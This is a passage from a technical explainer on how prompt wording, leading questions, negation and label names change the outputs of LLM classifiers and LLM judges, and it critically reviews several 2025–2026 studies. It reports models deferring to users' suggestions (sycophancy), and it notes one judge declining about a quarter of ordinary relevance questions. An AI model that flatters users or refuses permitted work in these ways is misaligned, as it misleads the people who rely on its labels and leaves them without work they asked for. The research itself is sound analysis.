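The two annotators' reported agreement on promises, before they resolved their disagreements, was a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. Alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. If promises and empty talk were equally common, an alpha of 0.48 would mean that the annotators initially disagreed on about 26% of the statements. If one label made up 80% of the statements, they would have disagreed on about 17%.

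Suppose people disagree about the correct label for a quarter of all texts, and a rewording changes the model's label for 20% of those texts and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is then 6.5%, but a test that left out the disputed texts would give 2%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for this dataset. Disputed texts matter in practice because a shop has to label every review, including those its own staff would disagree about.

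The statistical test also ignores some changes. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which counts the texts that only the first prompt labels correctly, $b$, and those that only the second labels correctly, $c$:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

If 100 of the 1,494 statements go from right to wrong and another 100 go from wrong to right, the test statistic is zero, although 13% of the labels have changed. If 120 go from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2.7 points and the statistic is 8, still below the 10.8 needed for the study's strict threshold of p < 0.001. The test was chosen to separate real changes in accuracy from random variation between runs, and it does this well, but it was not designed to show how many labels changed.

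*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* measured agreement on individual items instead. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the original labels and those from a second run.

| Second run | Outcome labels | Premise labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0.95 and 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.90 |
| Reworded prompt, same meaning | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Label names replaced with neutral codes | 0.57 | 0.55 |

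If chance agreement was about the same throughout, the reworded prompt gave the same outcome label as the original roughly 77% of the time and the same premise label roughly 84% of the time. Rewording changed many more labels than repetition did, even though the prompt defined its labels. This result comes from one judge prompt and one rewrite, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

Replacing the label names with codes such as "L1" had an even larger effect, although the definitions stayed the same. The model never used the code that stood for "posed but open". It had evidently relied partly on the ordinary meaning of the label names, so renaming a class can change which items the model assigns to it.

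Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers from each model for every text and wording, and had ten people label a smaller set of texts under each of ten wordings. Spelling mistakes in the instructions affected the models more than the people. Replacing the labels with alternatives shifted the answers of both, so some of the variation after a change of labels may reflect a real change in the question.

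### Why average accuracy can stay the same

Changes in individual labels tend to cancel out when accuracy is measured over many reviews. Suppose the shop has 1,000 reviews, of which 900 always get the same label and 100 have an equal chance of being labeled correctly or incorrectly in each run. The number of correct labels among these 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5, so accuracy over all the reviews has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Yet two runs differ on about 50 reviews, or 5% of the total.

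*LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran five open models five times at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of accuracy and macro-F1 never exceeded 0.8 points. The overall scores were stable, but individual websites may still have changed labels between runs.

A model's overall success rate can stay nearly the same across repeated runs while its results on individual items change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 was given the same prompts three times, though the task was to write software test cases rather than classify texts. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

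### Which texts change label

Errica and colleagues looked at the texts that rewording affected most. In TREC, the model has to classify questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person, a number or a description. The ten questions with the highest sensitivity in Llama 3 all asked about dates, such as "When is the summer solstice?" These questions are clear, but they are hard to classify because TREC puts dates in the class "Number" and the prompt did not include this rule.

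They added one sentence saying that questions about dates belong to "Number". Across the ten questions and 30 phrasings, the number of correct labels rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. The question about the year of John F. Kennedy's election was still the least reliable, with correct labels for 15 of its 30 phrasings, up from 10. They had chosen these ten questions because their labels were unstable, and they tested the new sentence only on them, so the result doesn't show how it would affect the rest of the dataset.

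Other unstable texts were hard for people too. Errica and colleagues themselves found many questions in the classes "Entity" and "Description" ambiguous, and Llama 3 was sensitive on both classes. In the CB entailment task, Llama 3 was most sensitive on neutral statements, which neither follow from the text nor contradict it.

A clearer rule can settle some of these cases. The shop could tell the model to label a review "mixed" whenever it contains both praise and a complaint, which would probably settle the battery review. A review that says "The battery is fine, I suppose, but the screen scratched" would still be difficult, because the shop would have to decide whether "fine, I suppose" counts as praise.

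## How leading, negated and misleading wording shifts the answer

The rewordings in the previous section kept the prompt's meaning and favoured no label, but other wordings suggest an answer. A manager at the shop might paste in the battery review and ask, "This one is negative, right?" The review and its correct label have not changed, but the suggestion leads many models to label it negative. A change of answer caused only by how the question is worded is called a framing effect.

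### When a changed answer is an error

Some answers should change with the question. "Is this review mixed?" and "Is this review negative?" have different correct answers. A changed answer is clearly an error only if a known rule links the correct answers to the two wordings. Let $f(x, w)$ be the model's answer to text $x$ under wording $w$, and let $g$ be the rule that turns the correct answer to the first wording into the correct answer to the second. The model has made an error if

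$$f(x, w_2) \neq g\big(f(x, w_1)\big)$$

For a harmless rewording, $g$ leaves the answer unchanged. For a negated question, it swaps yes and no, or true and false. This test doesn't require knowing the correct label. Two correct answers always fit the rule, so a mismatch means at least one answer is wrong. The table shows this test applied to the battery review, with "mixed" as the correct label.

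| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is this review positive, negative or mixed? | Mixed |
| Suggests the right label | This review is mixed, right? | Yes |
| Suggests a wrong label | This review is negative, right? | No |
| Negated | "This review is not mixed." True or false? | False |

A model that answers "mixed" to the neutral question and "yes" to the third has contradicted itself.

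The test fails when the rule is unclear. If the manager asks, "This review isn't mixed, right?", the answer "no" could mean "no, it isn't" or "no, you're wrong". A question can also take a label for granted. If the manager asks, "How negative is this review?", the model can answer "mixed" only by rejecting the question.

### Questions that suggest an answer

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 54,756 questions about 756 cases. The cases cover law (identifying legal issues and hearsay evidence), finance (sorting requests for advice), medicine (diagnosis) and instructions to simulated household robots. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones.

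The benchmark embeds a suggestion at three levels. At the root level, the question only names a category, as in "Is this a consumer question?" At the propositional level, it also adds a reason from the case, introduced by "based on". At the global level, the reason comes first, and the question then names the category it supports. Yes-or-no questions also have a plain and a negated form, so a model that always agrees gets half of them wrong.

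Kim and colleagues tested nine open models, which had to answer immediately, without reasoning. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy on neutral questions ranged from 55% to 62%. The table shows the results when the question named one of the options.

| Model | Names the right option | Names a wrong option | Gap in points | Reason first, right option | Reason first, wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
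| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 | 81.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 | 74.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 | 90.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 | 84.7% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 | 91.7% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 | 76.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 | 87.4% | 39.3% |
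| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 70.3% | 58.9% |

The gap has a simple interpretation. Suppose a model picks the named option on a share $q$ of the questions just because the question names it, and answers the rest with its ordinary accuracy $a$. Then

$$A_{\text{right}} = q + (1-q)\,a, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = (1-q)\,a, \qquad A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}} = q$$

By this estimate, the suggestion determines about 60% of Mistral 7B's answers and 6% of Llama 3.1 70B's. The estimate is rough, since it implies an ordinary accuracy of 65% to 69% for these two models, slightly higher than their accuracy with neutral wording. In every family, the larger models followed the suggestion less often, so they also scored lower when the suggestion was correct.

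Giving a reason for the wrong option had little added effect. Eight of the nine models were slightly more accurate when that reason came before the question naming the option.

Oddly, accuracy at the propositional level was 67% to 85% when the reason pointed to a wrong option, well above accuracy on the neutral questions. Kim and colleagues describe this level as more robust than the others. But in their worked example, the question names "courts", the correct category, and only the reason points to a wrong one, so the question may have given the models the answer. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which follow the named option most often, also scored highest at this level, which supports this explanation.

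In the yes-or-no version, average accuracy was 52% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. No model answered every version of any case correctly. That is a strict standard, because each case has about 63 versions. A model that got 98% of them right, with errors spread at random, would get every version right in only 28% of the cases.

Some of the benchmark's yes-or-no answers are also disputable. For the question of whether the legal case is a courts question based on the customer's dissatisfaction, the benchmark's answer is "no", although the case is a courts question. Negated questions that end in "right?" are ambiguous, as described above. The multiple-choice results are therefore stronger evidence.

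In the robot experiment, which used GPT-4.1 mini, suggestions had a small effect. The model completed 56% of the task on average with neutral instructions, 55% with a correct suggestion and 52% with a wrong one. For tasks with spatial constraints, the figures were 66%, 66% and 59%.

### "Should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) audited 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four statements, and each model received each statement 30 times. The table shows how often they agreed, averaged over the dilemmas.

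| Statement | Four small open models (1–4 billion parameters) | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not do it | 23% | 66% | 79% |
| He should pursue the goal even if he must do it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not pursue the goal if he must do it | 0% | 43% | 56% |

A model that agrees with "should" a quarter of the time ought to agree with "should not" about three quarters of the time. The US models came fairly close, while the small models rejected both statements most of the time. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, so they report that the small models' endorsement rose from 24% to 77%. The raw answers show that the small models tended to disagree with whatever the prompt proposed.

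Someone can consistently reject both statements by holding that the action is allowed but not required. When two people coded 198 of the responses by hand, they found only one that took this position. They also found that the agree-or-disagree scoring exaggerates the problem. Of 102 responses that the scoring counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those 39 contained reasoning that opposed it. In the small models, 32% of the coded responses contained reasoning that contradicted the decision, compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones.

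The prompt may have caused some of these contradictions because it didn't specify what the model should agree or disagree with. The answer "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" may express disagreement with the robbery rather than with the sentence. If so, part of the result is another effect of underspecified prompts. In the coded sample, adjusted for how it was drawn, 34% of responses from all the models supported the action under "should" and 26% under "should not". This drop is much smaller than the small models' reported rise from 24% to 77%.

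For each model, Elkins and Chun measured the largest difference across the four statements in the share of responses that counted as favouring the action. The difference was 0.86 for the two least stable models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B, and 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Size predicted stability poorly among the commercial models, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had a difference of 0.71. Reasoning seemed to help, as Grok 4.1's difference was 0.47 without it and 0.20 with it. Removing random sampling did not make the models more stable.

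These figures overstate the effect of negation, because two of the statements also mention the goal of the robbery. A person who opposes the robbery may still disagree with "He should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store."

### Positive and negative wording in tests of social bias

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) measured whether models show the same social bias when a question is worded positively or negatively. Some stories in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, mention two people but leave out the information needed to answer the question. Whether the question asks who is good at something or who is bad at it, the correct answer is "unknown", so naming either person is an error.

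The bias score runs from −100 (every answer goes against the stereotype) to 100 (every answer follows it). The table shows the scores of eight instruction-tuned models for stereotypes about disability.

| Model | Positive wording | Negative wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −13.3 | 28.1 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.6 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6.3 | 27.3 | 33.7 |
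| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.3 | 17.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.1 | 43.7 | 26.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 29.5 | 27.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B would have seemed almost unbiased if tested only with positive questions. The difference shrinks with size in the Llama and Qwen models but grows in Gemma. Disability was the worst category. For race, the difference ranged from 0.3 to 12.2 points.

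The direction of the effect depends on the task. In a second test, Lim and colleagues took 52 prompts that invite a stereotyped reply and had a language model write the opposite version of each. All eight models gave harmful replies more often to the positive versions than to their opposites. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 8.8% and 3.5%. They suggest that a stereotype is harder to recognise when it sounds like praise.

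In a third test, the models made yes-or-no decisions about people, and some questions were rewritten so that "no" became the favourable answer. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men with positive wording, but favoured men with negative wording. Llama 3.1 8B favoured non-binary people with both wordings.

The remedy, also called DeFrame, has the model rewrite the question with the opposite wording, draft a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This takes four model calls per question. On BBQ, it reduced the difference between wordings by 92% on average and the overall bias by 93%. Having the model revise its answer without considering the opposite wording was less reliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, that simpler revision cut the difference for disability from 12.3 to 2.1 points but widened the one for gender from 3.9 to 5.1. A model that answered "unknown"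 to every question would also score zero for bias, so the remedy still needs testing on questions that do have an answer.

### How models process "not"

One possible explanation for framing effects is that models handle "not" superficially. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be correct, but the models often still answered "Madrid".

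| Model | Same answer repeated after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |

Larger Gemma models did better, but GPT-5.6 Luna, released in 2026, did no better than Gemma 3 12B. The question is odd, however, and a model that treated "not" as a typo would also answer "Madrid".

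Yoon and colleagues studied the cases where negation changed the answer by swapping internal states between the plain and negated versions of each question. In Gemma 3 12B, the negation first alters the vectors at the words that define the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, the effect reaches the last position, where it shifts the vector in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

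The shift then weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens those that retrieve the general category of city names, and activates neurons that promote a default alternative, such as "Paris". By contrast, according to published accounts of human negation, people first retrieve the original answer and then use it to work out what to exclude.

This mechanism fails when the suppression is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. Consistent with this, the models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also did so more often when that answer happened to be the alternative they ranked highest. Confident labels are the safest under harmless rewording because they are far from a tie, but they carry the greatest risk under negation, where the correct response is to change the answer. If classification works the same way,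 a negated question could produce wrong labels on the shop's clearest reviews.

Two other studies support the view that models detect negation but use it poorly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were nearly perfect on plain prompts and all were much worse on negated ones, although their internal scores did respond to the negation. Switching off components that acted as shortcuts improved the answers to negated prompts. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found in 16 open models that the internal signal for false statements is not simply the reverse of the signal for true ones.

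*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". It also describes earlier work in which larger models ignored negation at least as much as smaller ones, and only instruction tuning helped.

### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect and tests whether models share it. Five models answered questions about legal texts, and the questions were worded in several ways. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you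 disagree that this clause is valid?"

Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no" in English, with no clear pattern in German or Polish. This conclusion comes from comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model chose the second option of the neutral question. But in the "disagree" form, "no" corresponds to the first option. Adding up the "yes" answers to the two forms is a more direct check. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of the two forms for each statement, so its two "yes" shares should add up to 100%. The table gives these shares for the 3,394 English questions, with sums taken before rounding.

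| Model | First option, neutral question | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o is close to consistent. The neutral question may have skewed the comparison because it always listed the same option first. If the models prefer the first option, they would choose it more often on the neutral question, which would make every yes-or-no form look like a move towards "no".

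The same sum for the moral dilemmas is 47% for the small open models, 91% for the US models and 116% for the Chinese ones. In the yes-or-no part of FramingQA, most models did better when the correct answer was "yes". Mistral 7B got all the "yes" questions right in 31% of cases, but never got all the "no" questions right. The lean therefore varies with the model and the format, so no single correction would suit them all.

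A bias towards the word "yes" also cannot explain the multiple-choice results in FramingQA, where the models chose among four options. Mistral 7B still chose the option named in the prompt on about 60% of the questions. It may have accepted the question's assumption, agreed with the user, or favoured the option because the prompt repeated its name, but the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

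### Agreement with the user

Training could encourage models to agree with users, because developers often tune chat models on human ratings of their replies. If raters prefer replies that confirm what they already think, the model learns to produce such replies. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues described this pattern, known as sycophancy, as models validating a user's position where an independent assessment is needed.

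Elkins and Chun doubt that simple sycophancy explains their results. A model that agreed with every statement would accept both "should" and "should not", but the small models mostly rejected both. Elkins and Chun leave open whether sympathy for the desperate father influenced the answers.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, measured the effect of training more directly by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions from memory. It then saw a paragraph arguing for a particular wrong option, for example that Virginia, rather than Delaware, was the first US state. The paragraph came either from the user or, supposedly, from the assistant earlier in the conversation. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that changed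 to the wrong option, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | From the user, before tuning | From the user, after tuning | From the assistant, before tuning | From the assistant, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.1% | 70.6% | 63.2% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 80.9% | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.5% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9% | 77.1% | 61.8% | 74.4% |

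Before tuning, false information misled all four models more easily when it was presented as the assistant's words than as the user's. After tuning, false information from the user misled all four more often, by 16 to 31 points, and the user had more influence than the assistant in every model except Qwen.

The instructions weaken the case for sycophancy because they told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", and the false paragraph was the document. A model that had learned to follow instructions better would rely on the paragraph more, even without sycophancy. Three of the four models also relied more on the paragraph when it came from the assistant, which fits this explanation. The study shows that tuned models give more weight to supplied text, but not how much of this comes from following the instruction and how much from deferring to the user.

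### Misleading instructions

A prompt can also mislead a model by describing the wrong task. Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for judging whether one sentence entails another in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* Good templates contained a suitable question, such as whether the first sentence justifies the second. Misleading templates contained a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates included an unrelated remark about cooking or grammar, and empty templates contained only the two sentences.

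After learning from a few labelled examples, the models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with good ones. Misleading templates sometimes slowed learning, but each model had at least one kind of bad template that barely lowered its performance. The models usually did much worse with empty templates.

Without examples, most of the models outside the instruction-tuned T0 family were close to guessing. T0++, the best of that family, distinguished between good and bad templates on average. Yet it scored 78% both with a good instruction and with a template for judging whether the second sentence was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar template would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

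The label words mattered more than the instructions. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22 points. The labels "cat" and "dog" with a good instruction often did worse than "yes" and "no" with an irrelevant one.

The same pattern appeared in ALBERT, an encoder with 235 million parameters; in T5 and the T0 models, which combine an encoder with a decoder, as Flan-T5 does; and in GPT-3, a decoder-only model with 175 billion parameters. Insensitivity to the meaning of instructions is therefore not unique to decoder-only models. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differed in size, and ALBERT was fine-tuned on the examples while GPT-3 only had them in its prompt.

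This finding is consistent with the rest of this section, where models react too strongly to wording, if a model responds more to particular words in the prompt than to the meaning of the whole prompt. The finding also reflects older models. Çelebi and Penczynski's full codebook greatly improved GPT 5.4's accuracy on the voting game, so newer models clearly use the content of instructions.

### Human framing effects and informative wording

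Experiments documented framing effects in people decades before language models existed, which weakens any claim that decoder architecture causes the problem. This does not make the models' answers correct, because the same test for errors applies to human annotators. Most of these studies did not put their questions to people, so they cannot show whether models are worse. Elkins and Chun list a human comparison as future work.

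A stronger objection is that a suggestion can be evidence. Suppose the model considers a review 60% likely to be mixed and 40% likely to be negative. A manager who has read it, and who names the right label 80% of the time, says that it is negative. If the manager's errors fall equally on the other two labels, this remark is eight times as likely for a negative review as for a mixed one:

$$\frac{P(\text{negative})}{P(\text{mixed})} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 5.3$$

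The model should now consider "negative" about 84% likely and change its answer.

The argument depends on the manager having read the review. When the shop sends the same prompt with a thousand reviews, whoever wrote the prompt had not seen any of them, so "This review is negative, right?" carries no information about a particular review, and any shift towards "negative" is an error. In FramingQA, the simplest multiple-choice questions name each of the three wrong options as often as the right one, so the named option is right a quarter of the time, no better than chance.

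A model that sees one question at a time cannot take this into account unless the prompt explains it. Han and colleagues tried a similar explanation, telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On one set of questions, this reduced the rate of adopting the false answer by 69% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-4o mini, but it hardly affected the four smaller open models.

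## What wording does to language models used as judges

Language models now assess much of what other language models write. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess a text or compare two texts. The shop might use one model to draft replies to its reviews and an LLM judge to check the drafts. Developers use judges to rank models, filter their output and guide their training.

### Verdicts, ratings and choices

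The shop can ask its judge for a yes-or-no verdict ("Does this reply state our returns policy correctly?"), a rating ("How polite is this reply, from 1 to 5?") or a choice ("Which of these two replies is better, A or B?"). In each case the judge returns a label from a short list, so the earlier findings on label words and option order also apply.

Ratings have an extra difficulty, because the judge has to decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, describe this with a model from educational testing. Each text has a hidden quality $\theta$, and each version of the prompt has its own thresholds $\beta_k$ between ratings. The probability of a rating of at least $k$ is:

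$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge separates better texts from worse ones. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is a quality of 0.5. A reply with a quality of 0.6 then gets at least a 4 with probability 0.55. If a new wording raises the threshold to 0.7, the probability falls to 0.45, and a 3 or lower becomes the more likely outcome. For a much better reply, with a quality of 2.0, the same shift lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.93.

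Rewording the prompt can change a judge's ratings of individual texts even when the judge agrees well with people on average. Most texts are far from a threshold between ratings and keep their rating, so the overall ranking hardly changes, but borderline texts move up or down.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had judges compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model on 80 items, ten times each, at temperature zero. One judge changed about 2.9% of its verdicts between runs, but the stronger model still won overall every time because the two models differed clearly in quality. Rewording can matter more when the models are closer in quality. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing the judge's prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of the models under test. The judges' verdicts also varied more than those of the human annotators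 in the paper's user study.

### Measuring the loss from rewording

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) is the broadest test of rewording. It first appeared in April 2026 and has since been heavily revised. The current benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. Judges decide whether a statement is factually correct, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choose the passage that better fits a search query, or choose the better of two chatbot replies. Each task has five prompts with the same meaning, and judges see each item under two of them. In the two choice tasks, they see every pair of passages or replies in both orders.

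Most of the 25 judges are small or mid-sized models, though they include Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None is from OpenAI. The models were accessed through six providers, and all but one judge ran at temperature zero.

The measure is rewording agreement minus repeat agreement:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}$$

If a judge gives 90% of items the same verdict under two wordings, and 97% the same verdict when an identical prompt runs twice, $\Delta$ is 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. Rewording the prompt lowers agreement by 7 percentage points more than repeating it does. For Claude Haiku 4.5's coherence ratings, agreement was 0.792 between wordings and 0.998 between identical runs, so $\Delta$ was −0.206.

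### Why a noisy judge can look stable

A judge that often contradicts itself on an identical prompt has little agreement left to lose. To see how this affects the measure, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of answer $k$ under the two wordings. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Subtracting the average of the first two sums from the third gives the expected value of $\Delta$ for one item:

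$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Suppose a judge with no randomness rates a reply 4 under the first wording and 3 under the second. The loss on this reply is ½(1 + 1) = 1, the largest possible. Now suppose a noisy judge gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4 under the first wording, and the second wording swaps these probabilities. The more likely rating again changes from 4 to 3, but the loss is only ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04.

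Bellibatlu saw this effect when running Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over the temperature. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and rewording agreement fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The measured loss, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less reliable in both respects.

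The main analysis therefore leaves out results with repeat agreement below 0.90, which removes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that had enough data. This rule can bias the results, because it selects them by one of the two numbers in the measure. Including the 11 would lower the average loss on coherence from 0.181 to 0.158 and raise the average loss on relevance from 0.034 to 0.039, but would not change the conclusions.

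The formula also shows that any effect of wording, however small, makes the expected $\Delta$ negative. A test that only rules out zero therefore gives little evidence of practical importance. Bellibatlu chose 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters and tested whether each task's average loss exceeded it.

### Results by task and developer

Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one developer share much of their training data and methods, so if one of them reacts to a wording, the others probably will too. Counting the seven as independent would make the averages look more certain than they are. Bellibatlu therefore grouped the judges by developer when estimating uncertainty, which made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as they would be without grouping. The intervals in the table are calculated from these standard errors and the number of developers.

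| Task | Format | Items | Judges included | Average loss | Approximate 95% interval | Passed the 0.02 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 | 0.114 to 0.248 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 250 | 24 | 0.057 | 0.029 to 0.085 | Yes |
| Preference | Choice of two | 130 | 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 | No |
| Relevance | Choice of two | 250 | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 to 0.058 | No |

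Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. When each judge was counted as independent, all four losses passed the 0.02 test, but when judges were grouped by developer, only the losses on coherence and factuality did. The loss on preference narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.04 that roughly doubles after correction for testing four tasks.

Failing the test does not show that judges are stable when they choose between texts, because for 13 of the 24 judges on relevance, the sample was too small to detect an effect of the size measured. Bellibatlu also set the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

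The published intervals are much narrower, for example 0.167 to 0.191 for coherence. They come from resampling the source texts while keeping the same judges, so they show how the average might change with other texts but not with other judges.

The choice of judge mattered about as much as the task. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.298. Newer models were not always more stable, since Llama 4 Scout lost 0.330. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more stable either.

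No independent person or model checked the assumption that the prompts in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing, although Bellibatlu published all the prompts and the differences within each pair look slight.

Some disagreements had little to do with judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer about a quarter of the relevance questions, which concerned COVID-19 research, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Of the answers Sonnet attempted, 22% were not in the required format. Bellibatlu excluded this result from the main analysis because its repeat agreement was only 0.789.

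### Why ratings change most

A five-point scale has more boundaries than a binary label, so rewording the prompt has more chances to change a text's rating. To measure this effect, Bellibatlu merged the ratings into two groups, high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), and recalculated the loss. It fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the finer scale accounts for about 59% of the original loss, though this percentage would change if the ratings were divided at a different point. The remaining 0.074 is still about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

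Most of the changes were small. Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings for 85% of the summaries. Its agreement was 0.94 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A one-point change matters little if the shop only wants an average politeness score, but it matters if the shop sends every reply rated 4 or higher without a human check.

Yes-or-no verdicts may only look more stable than ratings. If a judge's probability of "yes" falls from nearly 100% to just over 50%, its verdict stays the same, while a similar shift on a five-point scale could change the rating. The low losses on the two-option tasks could mean that the judges are stable or that the format hides their uncertainty.

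A wider scale also carries more information. Choi and colleagues had seven models rate chatbot replies on scales of three, five and seven points. They used each judge's ratings to infer hidden quality scores for the replies, then estimated what share of the variation in those scores came from differences between the replies rather than uncertainty in the estimates. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural the replies sounded, this share rose from 0.57 with three points to 0.95 with five, and stayed there with seven. For Llama 4 Maverick, it rose from 0.71 to 0.94, then fell to 0.81. Five points therefore seem better than three for telling texts apart, despite the extra flips. However, this share does not measure accuracy, because the hidden scores come from the judge's own ratings.

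Accuracy on the coherence task was poor. The best judge in *JudgeSense* matched the human rating for 45% of the summaries, while always answering "4" would have matched 35%. The human rating was a rounded average of three people's scores, so an exact match is hard to achieve.

The form of the rating scale can shift all the ratings in the same direction. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests run in 2025 by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In one test, the average rating for the presence of sexism in the same item was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. Padolsey suggests that models have learned to associate high numbers with praise, as in five-star reviews, and so avoid them when rating bad qualities. However, the lettered scale also reversed the order, with A standing for the most sexism, so the difference may not come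 from the letters alone.

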